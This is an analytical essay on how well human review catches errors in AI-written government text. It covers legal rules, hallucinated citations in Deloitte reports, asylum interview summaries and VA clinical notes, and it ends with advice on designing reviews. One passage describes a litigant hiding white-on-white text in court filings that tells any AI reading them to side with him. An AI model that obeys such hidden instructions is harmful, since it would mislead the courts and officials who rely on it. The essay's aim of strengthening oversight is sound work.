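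In the United States, M-25-21 sets the rules for "high-impact" AI. The memorandum presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including decisions on requests for important federal benefits, although an agency can document why a particular use is not. A use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so adding a caseworker shouldn't automatically remove it from the category. But the AI's output must be a principal basis for the decision, and an agency could argue that the summary only informed the caseworker's judgement. That argument is weak here because the summary supplied the only fact that mattered. It would be much stronger for a disability claim with medical evidence, an interview and room for judgement, though the Department of Veterans Affairs has classed its summaries of clinical data as high-impact. The memorandum doesn't cover benefits that the states run themselves, including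 unemployment insurance.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making differs in substance because it covers technology that "assists or replaces" the judgement of human decision-makers, so the summary falls within its scope even though a caseworker is involved. The Canadian government's guide to generative AI gives summarising a client's data as an example of a use that can affect how an officer views a case, and says the directive applies. A federal department must assess the system's likely impact on a four-level scale, and a person must make the final decision at the two highest levels. Other duties, such as giving the client an explanation, don't depend on whether the caseworker's involvement was meaningful. The Public Law Project (2023), a British legal charity, has named the directive as one of its positive examples of AI governance.

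### Whether these laws were written for scores

Much of this difficulty arises because lawmakers had a different kind of software in mind. In *When is a decision automated*, Palmiotto (2024) argues that the definitions in the GDPR and the AI Act do not cover systems that assist officials without replacing them. Her evidence comes from migration and asylum, where these systems are common.

A score is easier to regulate than a summary because it relates directly to the outcome. A court can find out how often a score below 40 leads to refusal, as the German court did for SCHUFA. There is no obvious way to do the same for a summary, which contains forty statements, differs for each claimant, and may influence the decision mainly by omitting a letter. An office could still measure that influence by having other caseworkers decide a sample of the same claims from the full files and counting how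 many results change, but none of the tests described here requires it to.

Drafting is even further from what the rules describe. Suppose the caseworker reads the file properly, decides to refuse the claim, and then has a model write the letter. A person made the decision, so Article 22A no longer matters. If the letter gives the wrong appeal deadline, the claimant may lose her chance to challenge the refusal, but the error occurred after the decision. Apart from general duties, the main protection against such errors is guidance such as the UK playbook, which a claimant can't easily enforce.

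There are reasons to leave most of this work outside the special rules. Officials have always relied on colleagues' notes and search tools, and if each use triggered a notice and a right to human intervention, claimants would receive notices about nearly everything and learn nothing from them. According to Mondaq, the ICO told the Joint Committee that AI's challenges to privacy and data protection were not "insurmountable under the current legislation". The definitions are also broader than critics sometimes suggest, since "automated processing" in the GDPR isn't limited to scores, and the AI Act's definition of AI includes systems that generate content.

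The GDPR makes too much depend on whether the caseworker was meaningfully involved, because the claimant gets either all the safeguards or none of them. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* argues that the law should recognise degrees of human involvement. Canada's directive shows that a government can write rules for assistance, with duties that increase with the effect on the person, without treating each summary as a decision.

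### What administrative law can add

General administrative law also addresses the gap, because it binds public bodies alongside data protection law. It applies to the refusal whether a model, a colleague or no one prepared the summary.

Courts have long allowed decision-makers to rely on summaries, within limits. In a 2005 case about a ban on the herbal medicine kava-kava, the English Court of Appeal accepted that a minister need not read everything his officials had read. But what the officials knew did not count as his own knowledge, so if their briefing left out something he was legally bound to consider, his decision would be unlawful. The court upheld the ban because he was not legally bound to consider the material the briefing had left out.

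The High Court of Australia reached the opposite result in *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986). A minister had to consider how a grant of land to Aboriginal owners would affect others. A mining company had told his department the true location of its uranium deposit, which meant it stood to lose much more from the grant. The summary the minister received didn't mention this. The court held that he had failed to consider something the law required him to consider, even though nobody had shown it to him. If a model leaves a crucial doctor's letter out of a summary and the caseworker never opens the file, a claimant could make much the same argument.

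English courts can also correct some plain errors of fact, under conditions the Court of Appeal set out in *E v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004). The mistake must concern an existing fact that is uncontentious and objectively verifiable. The claimant must not have been responsible for the mistake, and it must have played a material part in the reasoning. The £16,500 figure seems to meet all of these conditions, since a bank statement in the office's own file shows £6,500. In practice the claimant would rarely need to go to court. In Britain she can ask the department to reconsider most benefit decisions and then appeal to a tribunal, which looks at the facts afresh and wouldn't have to decide whether the caseworker's involvement was meaningful.

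Administrative law therefore works better than Article 22A for this claimant. It lets her challenge the wrong figure directly, and the remedy is a correct decision, whereas Article 22C would give her only a chance to obtain one. Administrative law works less well when she can't see the error. If the refusal mentions savings of £16,500, she knows what to dispute, but if it says the medical evidence doesn't support her claim, she can't tell from it that the model skipped a letter. She may not know that a model was involved. A tribunal that corrects her decision also has no particular reason to ask about the other 199 errors the reviewers missed that month.

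Administrative law is unsettled about what counts as a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian tax official used a computer template to generate a letter telling a taxpayer that a lump sum would settle his debt, including the interest. He paid, but the tax office later demanded more interest. Two of the three judges held that the letter did not contain a binding decision to waive the interest, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching that conclusion. The third thought the law should adapt to how governments now make decisions.

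If a caseworker mistakenly sent out a model's draft awarding a benefit, without having considered the claim, an Australian office could use the majority's reasoning to argue that it had awarded nothing. Australian social security law partly avoids the problem by treating the decisions of approved computer programs as the official's own. This covers programs that a department has formally arranged to decide claims, but it would hardly cover a chatbot someone used to draft a letter.

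## What went wrong in government documents and case records

Most known failures of review in government involve footnotes in published reports. Australia has the best-documented case because freedom-of-information requests uncovered the emails and letters behind it.

### A welfare report in Australia

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the IT system that automatically penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The department agreed to let Deloitte use a tool based on ChatGPT to analyse the system's code. A letter from Deloitte, which the Department of Finance later released, describes two further uses of AI just before delivery. Staff gave the software a list of sources and some draft citations, and asked it to complete the citations in the right style. They also used it to shorten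 a summary of a court case.

Both jobs carry a risk even though the facts were supposedly in the prompt, because a model may make up any missing part of a citation. The final report, dated 4 July 2025, had six footnotes, each with a different page range, citing a book about Australia's welfare agency that the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford never wrote, though the report named her as its author. The report also quoted a judge from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs.

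Deloitte had trained everyone on the team to check AI outputs against the source material. In its letter, Deloitte said that staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. The department also had a chance to catch them. Three days before delivery, an official sent Deloitte a list of twelve formatting problems, nine about broken links and three about page numbers, according to emails that DEWR released. The footnotes for Crawford's supposed book contained no links, so testing links could not have exposed it.

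The academic Christopher Rudge identified the errors, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025). The department heard about them on 22 August, when an Australian Financial Review journalist asked about several sources that didn't seem to exist. That afternoon Deloitte proposed to tell the press that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". Five days later the journalist asked about the invented quotation.

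Officials then went through the footnotes one by one, and their spreadsheet marks more than 40 entries in the final report for review. Many are slips a person could easily have made, such as a wrong year or two authors' first names swapped. Others are works the officials couldn't find, including an article attributed to Carolyn Adams about the lessons of the social security system. The spreadsheet lists Deloitte's alternative, a real article by Adams about the structure of Australia's information regulator. If a source on a different subject can replace the missing one without changing the argument, the argument probably never relied on a source.

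Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had informed DEWR of the cause of the errors. In a letter that DEWR released, its deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, replied that Deloitte had never told the department that AI was the cause. Deloitte also acknowledged that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI. It supplied a corrected version on 26 September, with new footnotes and a rewritten account of the court case, and said that its findings and recommendations still stood. DEWR replaced that version too, in February 2026, to make further corrections, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

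In a letter of apology on 14 October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". This is hard to reconcile with its September letter, which said that staff had reviewed the output in line with their training and the firm's policies. Other firms with similar processes should worry if staff followed the process and it failed, but the case is little evidence of how well the process works if staff skipped it.

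Deloitte repaid its final instalment, which was A$97,587.11 including tax, according to Rishniw's letter. This was about 22% of the contract's value of about A$440,000. Finance officials gave the Senate the same refund figure, according to Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), and CFO Dive converts it to about US$63,000. Some accounts give US$290,000 because they confuse the refund with the value of the whole contract.

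### Invented sources elsewhere

Deloitte's Canadian firm had already delivered a report with the same fault. In May 2025, Newfoundland and Labrador published the firm's 526-page plan for staffing the province's health service. The plan cost nearly C$1.6 million and was online for six months before a local news site discovered that some of the research it cited doesn't exist (The Independent, *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I*).

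One of the invented articles supposedly weighed the costs and benefits of recruiting health workers within the province instead of overseas, CTV News reports. A government might well rely on such a study to decide where to recruit. Another invented article listed Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing researcher, as an author with six others, but she had worked with only three of them, according to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025). Deloitte Canada said that it had used AI only to support a small number of citations and that it stood by its recommendations.

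Global News' *Deloitte report for Newfoundland government found to have apparently false citations* reports that the province asked Deloitte to check its own work. Radio-Canada had also found false citations in the province's education plan that September. Companies that bid for provincial contracts must now say whether they intend to use AI, and the province can audit that use, according to paNOW's *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026). Such a declaration might have prompted someone to check the footnotes more closely, but it would not have replaced that check.

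The "Make America Healthy Again" report, which a US presidential commission published in May 2025, cited at least seven studies that don't exist. The news site NOTUS discovered this a week later, partly by asking the supposed authors. The White House blamed formatting problems and issued a corrected version. It never confirmed that anyone had used AI, though reporters found traces of OpenAI's software in some of the report's web addresses.

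South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026 because at least 6 of its 67 sources were invented. Outside researchers found that 26 of the 492 footnotes (about 5%) in a report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, were wrong.

These shares suggest that the documents received little checking. An official who picked 20 of the South African sources at random and tried to find them would have had about an 89% chance of hitting at least one invented source. With ten sources, the chance would have been 64%. An official could have checked ten and found nothing wrong, but it is more likely that nobody tried.

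### A football match that never took place

In autumn 2025, West Midlands Police in England gave a local safety group its intelligence on fans of Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club due to play at Aston Villa. The group barred the visiting fans. Part of the police material concerned an earlier match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham that had never taken place.

The chief constable told MPs that his force didn't use AI and that the false result had come from a Google search. In January 2026 he corrected this and said the result had come from Microsoft Copilot. He retired that month, after the Home Secretary said she had lost confidence in him.

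A football fixture is easy to check, yet neither the police force nor the safety group caught the invented one. The police inspectorate criticised the force more broadly for looking for evidence that supported a ban. That fits the experiments on selective adherence, in which people tended to accept a recommendation that matched what they already believed. It also means that the invented match can't be the only reason for the ban, and the safety group might have made the same decision without it.

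The error came out because a ban on Israeli fans was a national controversy and MPs questioned the police about their evidence, which was not a published report with a list of sources. Few local policing decisions get that kind of attention, and decisions about individual claimants or patients hardly ever do.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

The most useful British figures on records about individuals come from a 2024 pilot of the tool that summarises asylum interviews. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) says that the transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. Technical specialists checked every summary before any decision-maker saw it and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or had missing information. Officials handled those cases in the usual way.

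The 9% covers only the faults that specialists found in the model's raw output. It doesn't show how many they missed, or how many of the faults could have changed a decision. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out that outsiders don't know how the faulty summaries were spread across nationalities, languages, or simple and complex cases. The average could hide a much higher rate for, say, people who had spoken through an interpreter.

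The evaluation's widely quoted finding that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries that passed the check is also weaker than it looks, because it represents six of 26 survey respondents. The Home Office ran a second survey after a later phase of the pilot but left it out of the analysis because only six people replied.

Officials who had the summaries went through transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster than a comparison group, which implies a fall from about 72 minutes to 49. The times came from the officials' own logs, covering 334 cases with the tool and 95 without, and don't include the time specialists spent checking the summaries. Some users said they saved little time because the summaries didn't show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers had left out references to keep the pilot simple, so an official who doubted one sentence might have to search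 50 pages for its source.

The Home Office also had quality assessors review a sample of decisions from both groups, and they upheld a similar proportion in each. This is mildly reassuring, but specialists had already removed the summaries they considered faulty, so the result is evidence only about summaries that experts have screened. None of the officials interviewed thought that a summary had influenced their decisions, but this is weak evidence because people are often poor judges of what has influenced them.

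The tool went into regular use on 27 April 2026. An MP had asked how the Home Office would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, replied for the government that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. He added that there were regular quality checks on interviews and decisions, and that the department was setting out its arrangements for evaluation and feedback. He did not mention specialists checking each summary. If that check has ended and the tool has not improved since the pilot, roughly one summary in eleven now reaches a caseworker with a fault that would previously have stopped it from being passed on.

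The main protection is therefore the rule that officials must read everything, but this conflicts with the purpose of the tool. An official who reads a 50-page transcript in full doesn't save much time by reading a summary as well. The summary could still help her refresh her memory of a transcript she has already read, which is how some users in the pilot described using it. On a busy day, though, it would be tempting to read only the summary.

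Asylum seekers could spot errors in the summaries most easily. But they don't see them, according to a legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law website. The lawyers who wrote the opinion understood that applicants weren't even told that officials would use AI.

### Social workers' notes

Many British councils have given social workers software that transcribes conversations and drafts records from them. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, studied the software's use in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. Its researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a social care advice organisation.

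Writing for the institute in *Scribe and prejudice*, Parker (2026) says that AI transcription tools could let social workers spend considerably more time with the people in their care, but that outputs could have serious consequences if nobody reviews them properly. Staff were enthusiastic about the tools, and many reported saving time, but the institute called councils' assessments of them "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*.

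The study found that social workers accepted full responsibility for what the tools wrote. But they differed a great deal over how reliable the tools were and what having a human in the loop meant, according to the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*. Two colleagues could therefore both sign their notes in good conscience after doing different amounts of checking. This resembles the responsibility gap that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven worried about, except that here the people who accept the blame don't agree on what they are supposed to do.

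The institute's 39 interviews are evidence mainly about working habits, which the Home Office's percentages hardly cover. They can't provide an error rate, and the institute didn't design the study to produce one.

A social worker may notice that the note of a visit attributes a remark to the wrong person, because she was there. An asylum caseworker who knows an applicant only from a transcript doesn't have that advantage. But the social worker becomes less able to spot such errors as her memory of the visit fades. If the council deletes the recording, a manager who opens the file a year later has nothing to compare the note with.

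### Clinical notes at Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) lets its health staff use two general chat tools with patient information: VA GPT, which it built, and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. A doctor can paste in clinical details, ask for a note or a summary, and copy the result into the patient's record. In June 2026 the department's inspector general reported on this practice in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*.

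The inspectors read policies, internal messages and minutes, and interviewed leaders in the health service and the IT office. They did not compare notes written with AI against what had happened in appointments, so the review has no error rate for VA records. (They did use Copilot Chat themselves, to go through interview transcripts and other evidence, and say they checked its output against the originals.)

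VA had no way to measure how much its staff used the tools for clinical work, so the inspectors looked at an app that two employees had built for colleagues to share prompts. Of the 135 prompts on it, 79 (nearly 59%) were clinical: 56 for writing notes, 17 for summaries and 6 for other purposes. This percentage doesn't measure use, because staff chose which prompts to upload and any prompt could have been used many times or never.

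VA had left the checking to the people using the chat tools. Its leaders compared the tools to search engines and stressed the user's responsibility. One told the inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". The inspectors called the comparison to search engines flawed, because a search engine links to existing pages while a chat tool writes something new. A doctor who follows a link can see who wrote the page and decide whether to trust it, but a generated note has no author to judge, so she has to check it against the material she pasted in.

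VA was much stricter with a product that does nearly the same job. It was piloting Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to an appointment and drafts the note. VA classed the product as high-impact, which required safeguards such as testing before use and additional human oversight. None of those requirements applied if a doctor gave Copilot Chat a transcript of the same appointment and asked for a note, even though a wrong note from either product could harm the patient.

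VA could have tested the 56 shared prompts for writing notes, since each had a definite task. Its leaders thought some safeguards impractical for a general tool, and they had a point, because nobody can test a chatbot on everything staff might ask it to do. In the memorandum that requires safeguards for high-impact AI, the White House also tells agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy.

The inspectors cite a 2025 study by Asgari and colleagues of AI-written clinical notes. It found a hallucination rate of 1.5%, and 44% of the hallucinations were major, meaning that they could have affected diagnosis or treatment if nobody had corrected them. The rate of major hallucinations was therefore about 0.7%. If that rate applies to each sentence independently, about 23% of 40-sentence notes would contain at least one major hallucination, or fewer if errors cluster in difficult notes. The tools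 also left out 3.5% of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were major. None of these figures comes from VA's own tools.

The inspectors also searched VA's system for reporting medical errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence of safety, because the system had no category for AI and nothing in a patient's record showed that a chat tool had helped to write it. If a wrong dose in a generated summary harmed a patient, the safety manager would probably report the harm but might never learn where the dose came from. The inspectors had already warned in January, in VA OIG's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the health service had no formal means to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI.

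VA accepted two of the three recommendations and accepted the third in principle. It plans to set rules for clinical use of the chat tools, put the tools through quality checks before and after release, and add AI to the reporting system. The target date for all three recommendations is April 2027. The chat tools have stayed in use, so by then some patients' records will contain years of AI-written notes that nobody can identify as such.

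### Why outsiders find footnotes

Anyone with an internet connection can check whether a book exists in a few minutes and without permission, and the supposed author can confirm or deny it by email. A published report may also have hundreds of readers, some of whom know the field well enough to be surprised by a title they haven't seen.

If each of *n* outside readers has a chance *q* of checking a false reference, the chance that at least one of them does so is

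1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If each reader has only a 1% chance of checking a report (*q* = 1%), there is a 99% chance that at least one of 500 readers will check it. That chance depends far more on the number of readers than on how careful any one of them is.

A claimant's file in the invented benefits office may have no outside readers. If the summary overstates her savings, a journalist can't check it against her bank statement, because both are confidential. A search engine wouldn't help either, because her savings aren't published anywhere.

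The claimant would recognize the error at once if she saw it. Data protection law lets her ask for a copy of her records, but she would first need a reason to suspect a mistake. If the model had instead understated her savings, she might not want to point it out. Even if she notices that a summary leaves out a handwritten letter from her doctor, she can't tell from her one file whether the model skips handwritten letters for everyone. An auditor with access to thousands of files could tell, but only if the records show which summaries a model wrote, and VA's records didn't.

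Published documents also have parts that outsiders can't check. The Deloitte report in Australia relied on interview records that the firm held on file. DEWR's spreadsheet marks those references as accurate but not publicly available. The most important use of AI in the project was to analyze the department's code, and outsiders can't repeat that analysis. Nobody has shown that the tool misread the code, but the academics and journalists who found the invented book couldn't check. A mistake in that analysis would have mattered more to jobseekers than the invented book did.

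Discovering that a real source doesn't support a claim also takes more work than discovering that a source doesn't exist. The Deloitte report cited an article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney under the wrong title. In an enquiry, the journalist added that the article argued against the position Deloitte used it to support, which only somebody who had read it could have noticed. Deloitte called the apparent conflict "largely academic in nature", an argument it could not have made about a book that didn't exist.

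Invented sources dominate the public record of AI errors at least partly because they are easy to find and prove. They may not be the most common error in government text, and they are probably not the most harmful.

### What a list of incidents leaves out

The number of incidents that reach the public depends on several things at once:

known incidents = outputs × error rate × share that reviewers miss × share that comes to light

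The table shows three invented offices that each produce 10,000 summaries a month and have two known incidents. Usually, only the number on the left is available.

| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the summaries | AI | AI | Caseworkers |
| Material errors | 500 | 500 | 250 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 60% | 90% | 20% |
| Errors left after review | 200 | 50 | 200 |
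| Share of those that comes to light | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| Known incidents | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Office B has by far the best review, but a larger share of the errors it misses come to light, perhaps because it shows claimants their summaries, so it looks no better from outside. Office C doesn't use AI and leaves as many errors as office A. Journalists looking only for AI errors would write about offices A and B and miss the errors at office C. An office that discouraged complaints could report no incidents even if it made errors.

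Successful checks rarely leave a record. A reviewer who changes £16,500 to £6,500 and moves on has prevented a wrongful refusal, but nobody will hear about it. In its September letter, Deloitte said that its staff corrected some of the AI's errors, but not how many. A review that missed twenty errors would be close to useless if it had fixed only five, but would have worked quite well if it had fixed five hundred. The published report would look the same either way. Unusually, the Home Office pilot recorded the faulty summaries that specialists caught, but nobody counted the ones they missed.

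The incidents also don't show how often people would have made errors without AI. The Australian spreadsheet lists wrong dates, a misspelt name and a report with the wrong number, all kinds of mistakes that appeared in footnotes long before language models. A person would rarely invent a whole book by accident, so an invented book is good evidence that somebody used AI, but it doesn't show that reports written with AI have more wrong references overall. The number of errors found may also rise simply because more people have started looking.

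Of the cases here, only the asylum pilot had a comparison group that worked without the tool. The pilot compared times and the quality of decisions, but not the accuracy of what officials took from the transcripts. To find out whether the summaries improved or reduced that accuracy, the Home Office would have to give its specialists notes that caseworkers made without the tool, and see whether the specialists rejected more or less than 9% of them.

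## How to design a review that finds errors

Most of the organisations in these cases could truthfully have said that a person checked the output. The public sector practitioner Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says ‘human review', send it back*, argues that this is too vague to count as a safeguard. A reviewer must be able to see what matters and have a way to verify it, and her approval must still apply to the text the organisation eventually uses. Any of these can fail while the others work. Mondaq's *The Difference Between An AI Control And A Description Of One* similarly distinguishes between a written promise of review, the arrangements for carrying it out, and the evidence that it was done.

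Regulators, suppliers and practitioners write much of the advice on setting up a review, and they rarely test it. The evidence for a step is often a case in which someone skipped it and the review failed. Such a case shows that this can happen, but not how many errors the step would prevent.

### Deciding what to give the model

Some tasks are a poor fit for a model however good the review is. In 2025 the Dutch Data Protection Authority consulted on a draft about human involvement in automated decisions, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). It issued its guidelines that July, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025). The draft set aside the question of whether an algorithm was a suitable tool at all, but several respondents raised it about some decisions, according to the authority's *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke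 Tussenkomst* (2025). The draft describes a civil servant who used to assess a family's finances by talking to them at home and now has only an online form. She could check a summary against the form perfectly and still not learn what the visit would have told her.

The New Zealand Government lists the option of not using generative AI as an alternative to adding more oversight. A practical test is whether checking the output takes less work than doing the task. Hopkins gives the example of a tool that saves ten minutes of drafting but adds fifteen minutes of checking by an experienced colleague. He thinks this may still be a sensible trade, as long as the organisation knows it is making one.

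Narrowing a task can make the output easier to check. Surrey County Council in southern England needed to know how a reorganisation of local government would affect its contracts. Its supplier, Whitespace, describes the project in *From AI pilot to operational use*, published by the technology trade body techUK. The software searched thousands of contracts for particular things, such as termination clauses, rather than assessing each contract as a whole. A reviewer can read a clause and decide whether it lets the council end the contract, which is much easier than judging whether a general assessment is right. Whitespace gives no error rates, so the benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

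An office that uses a model has to decide which outputs to review most closely. Otherwise a reviewer may spend as long on an appointment letter as on a summary that could end someone's benefit. Singapore's January 2026 framework for AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as write text, calls for human approval only at critical and irreversible steps, according to *Menneskelig kontroll av KI*, a Norwegian opinion piece from Digi.no. The piece reports no results.

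In the invented benefits office, sorting by harm can fail if it relies on the figures in the model's summaries. If a file shows savings of £16,500 and the model writes £6,500, the summary looks like a routine award and would be sorted as low risk, although the error could lead to an overpayment that the claimant later has to repay. It is safer to sort by facts the model didn't write, such as the type of claim or whether the file contains handwriting.

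### Naming the checks

An instruction to "double-check" leaves the reviewer to work out what checking involves. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) complain that guidelines and software keep including instructions to audit, review and double-check, while the mechanisms people would need to do so are "virtually absent". Their position paper is about AI agents, but the complaint applies equally to a summarising tool.

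The Government of British Columbia is more specific. It tells staff to verify names, dates, statistics, quotations, citations and references to laws against authoritative sources, and to check that links work, are up to date and lead to relevant material. Staff should also look for contradictions, biased wording and internal details, such as project codes or folder paths, that the model has picked up from the prompt. An official using this list would probably have caught Deloitte's invented book. The province doesn't report how many errors its staff catch with the list.

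British Columbia's list has two weaknesses for case summaries. It suggests rewording the prompt if the output is flawed, but the model then writes a new text, which may fix one error and introduce another, so the reviewer has to start checking again. The larger weakness is that the list doesn't tell staff to go back through the source for what the model left out, although it does ask them to look for missing context and check whether the output fully answers the question. A reviewer can trace every figure in a summary to the file and still miss a doctor's letter that the summary omits.

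Checking the citations in a draft cannot reveal a relevant case that the draft never cites. In *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (Florida Fourth District Court of Appeal, 2026), a lawyer said he normally had AI research and draft a document, then verified every citation himself. The petition he filed was full of false citations. He told the court that he had removed them but filed the wrong draft by mistake, and he supplied the version he had meant to file. That version still omitted the case law against his argument, which had settled the point since at least 1979.

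To find omissions, a reviewer has to start from the source. In the benefits office, ordinary software could list every document in the file, and the reviewer would check that each one is either used in the summary or left out for a reason. The Florida case is a good argument for such a check, but it doesn't show how well reviewers would perform it.

The evidence is slightly better for comparing a text with an independent source. Hopkins describes a court case, *Arbuckle v Tanner*, in which AI-generated transcripts carried a real transcriber's name, registration number and signature, although she had not produced them. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies, and then contacted the transcriber. Hopkins points out that nobody found the problem by rereading the same document more closely. This is only one case, though, and the lawyers had a motive to look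 for errors because they were on the opposing side.

### What the reviewer sees, and in what order

Reviewers often won't check a sentence if they have to search fifty pages for its source. The software in Surrey displayed each finding with a confidence level and a reference to the relevant clause, and reviewers could examine the source material. Users of the Home Office's asylum summaries lacked this. The supplier of the Surrey software warns that confidence levels can direct attention but don't guarantee that a finding is correct. It doesn't say how much time the references saved or how many errors reviewers caught with them.

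References can also mislead. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, doctors often gave up a right answer when they thought a citation supported the system's wrong one. Showing the whole page beside the summary, rather than a link or a single sentence, would at least let the reviewer see what surrounds the cited passage. But references lead only to material the model used, so a reviewer who checks nothing else will miss whatever the model skipped.

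She also needs to see what the model received, which may differ from the document on her screen. Hopkins mentions a Connecticut case in which a man representing himself hid tiny white text on a white background in his court filings. Most of it instructed any AI system that read the filings to agree with him. The trick failed because the court wasn't using AI to decide the matter. In the benefits office, a bad scan could cause the same mismatch by accident. The bank statement might show £6,500 while the text extracted from it contains £16,500. Showing her the image, the extracted text and the summary side by side would make that error much easier to spot.

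The order matters because people tend to hold on to the first figure or label they see, which psychologists call anchoring. The Dutch regulator suggests having reviewers make several decisions before they see the algorithm's output, then comparing the two, a method it calls cognitive forcing. It cites no trial of this method, and the dermatology experiment suggests the benefit may be modest, since doctors there answered first and still gave up some right answers after seeing the system's. Nobody in that experiment saw the system's answer first, so it doesn't show whether answering first helped.

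In casework, forming a view first means reading the file before the summary, which uses up most of the time the summary was meant to save. This makes sense mainly where a decision about a person depends on the output. For other work, the office could do it with a few cases a week. Regularly deciding claims from the file alone would also give caseworkers practice, which matters if Mitchell and colleagues are right that long use of automation erodes the skills overseers need.

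### Time and the power to refuse

Reviewers who find an error may still let it through if they fear punishment for correcting it. When Poland's public employment services introduced a profiling algorithm, a handbook for staff said that the system recorded any change they made. A trainer warned them not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". Research cited by the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that staff rarely overrode the algorithm, partly because they feared punishment. This evidence doesn't show how many of the algorithm's results staff should have changed.

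The Polish case creates a difficulty in designing a review, because an office can't study its reviewers' work without recording their changes. The problem in Poland seems to have been that only corrections could lead to awkward questions. If the office also recorded approvals and sometimes asked reviewers to explain them, approving a summary would no longer be the safer choice. The Dutch regulator advises against punishing reviewers for honest mistakes, but still recommends assessing the quality of their work.

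Reviewers also have to know how to reject a system's output. The regulator imagines a manager who receives an alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that it concerns the wrong person, but has never learned how to change the system. Universiteit Leiden (2026) describes a chapter on the EU AI Act in which the legal scholar Melanie Fink treats the reviewer's working environment, authority and understanding of the system as markers of effective oversight.

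The Dutch regulator says that no single review time suits every context, and recommends finding out before launch how long reviewers need. The benefits office could give its reviewers summaries with known errors under different time limits and see at what point more time no longer helps them find more errors. Managers who wanted a three-minute target would then know roughly how many errors reviewers would miss at that pace.

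### Approving one version

If the Florida lawyer's excuse is true, a review found the false citations but had no effect because a different file went to the court. The judges did not accept this as an excuse and referred him to the state's professional body. A government office could make the same mistake when several drafts of a letter sit in one folder, or when a colleague edits a summary after the reviewer has signed it.

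Software can block a letter if its text has changed since the reviewer approved it. It calculates a short code, called a hash, from the approved text, and the system that sends the letter calculates another from the text it is about to send. Changing even one character almost certainly produces a different code, so the system can block the letter if the two codes don't match. This check doesn't rely on anyone's attention, so no behavioural experiment is needed to show that it works. It doesn't detect errors in the text the reviewer approved.

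A signed certification is a weaker safeguard. Two Florida court circuits now require people who file documents to certify that they have independently verified every citation and any language drafted by generative AI, according to The Florida Bar's *11th and 17th circuits order disclosure, certification of AI use*. The threat of sanctions gives lawyers a reason to check, but a lawyer could sign in good faith and still attach the wrong draft.

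The office should keep the text from before and after review, along with the name and version of the model, the instruction, and the documents the model received. If somebody later discovers that one version of the model skips handwritten letters, the office can find every claimant it affected. Veterans Affairs could not have done this for the notes its staff wrote with chat tools.

### Finding out what reviewers miss

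Even with all of these steps in place, reviewers might still miss half the errors, so the office has to test the reviewers. The Dutch regulator recommends what it calls mystery shopping, in which an organisation deliberately introduces misleading data or outputs and sees whether the reviewer objects. Airports similarly project images of fictional weapons onto baggage scans.

If the benefits office plants 100 errors over several months and its reviewers catch 60, the best estimate of their detection rate is 60%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 69%. That estimate covers only the kinds of error the office planted. A test made up of wrong dates, which are easy to plant, doesn't measure whether reviewers notice missing letters, so the office should copy the errors that past audits have found. It also needs to keep a reliable list of the planted errors and remove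 each one before anyone decides the claim. The regulator warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly, so an office that used the results mainly to discipline reviewers could end up with the Polish problem.

Second readers offer another way to estimate what reviewers miss. If two people independently read the same summaries, the overlap between their findings indicates how many errors there are in total. Ecologists use the same method to count fish:

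estimated errors = (errors A found × errors B found) / errors both found

If 1,000 summaries contain 50 errors and two readers each find 30, with 18 found by both, the estimated total is 30 × 30 / 18 = 50. Together the readers have found 42 different errors, so about eight remain.

The method fails if some errors are invisible to both readers. Suppose 20 of the 50 errors are omissions, and neither reader opens the full file. Each finds 24 of the other 30, with 19 in common. The estimated total is now about 30, and they have found 29 between them, so they would conclude that they had missed about one error when they had missed 21. Two readers are useful only if at least one of them works from the full file.

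The EU AI Act requires at least two people to confirm certain biometric identifications. The legal scholar Johann Laux doubts that two people can gain much from pooling their judgements, and suggests that a third would be needed. He is probably right about matters of opinion, where two people who disagree have no way to settle the matter. But on a question of fact, such as whether a bank statement shows £6,500, one reader's objection is enough to make both check the statement again.

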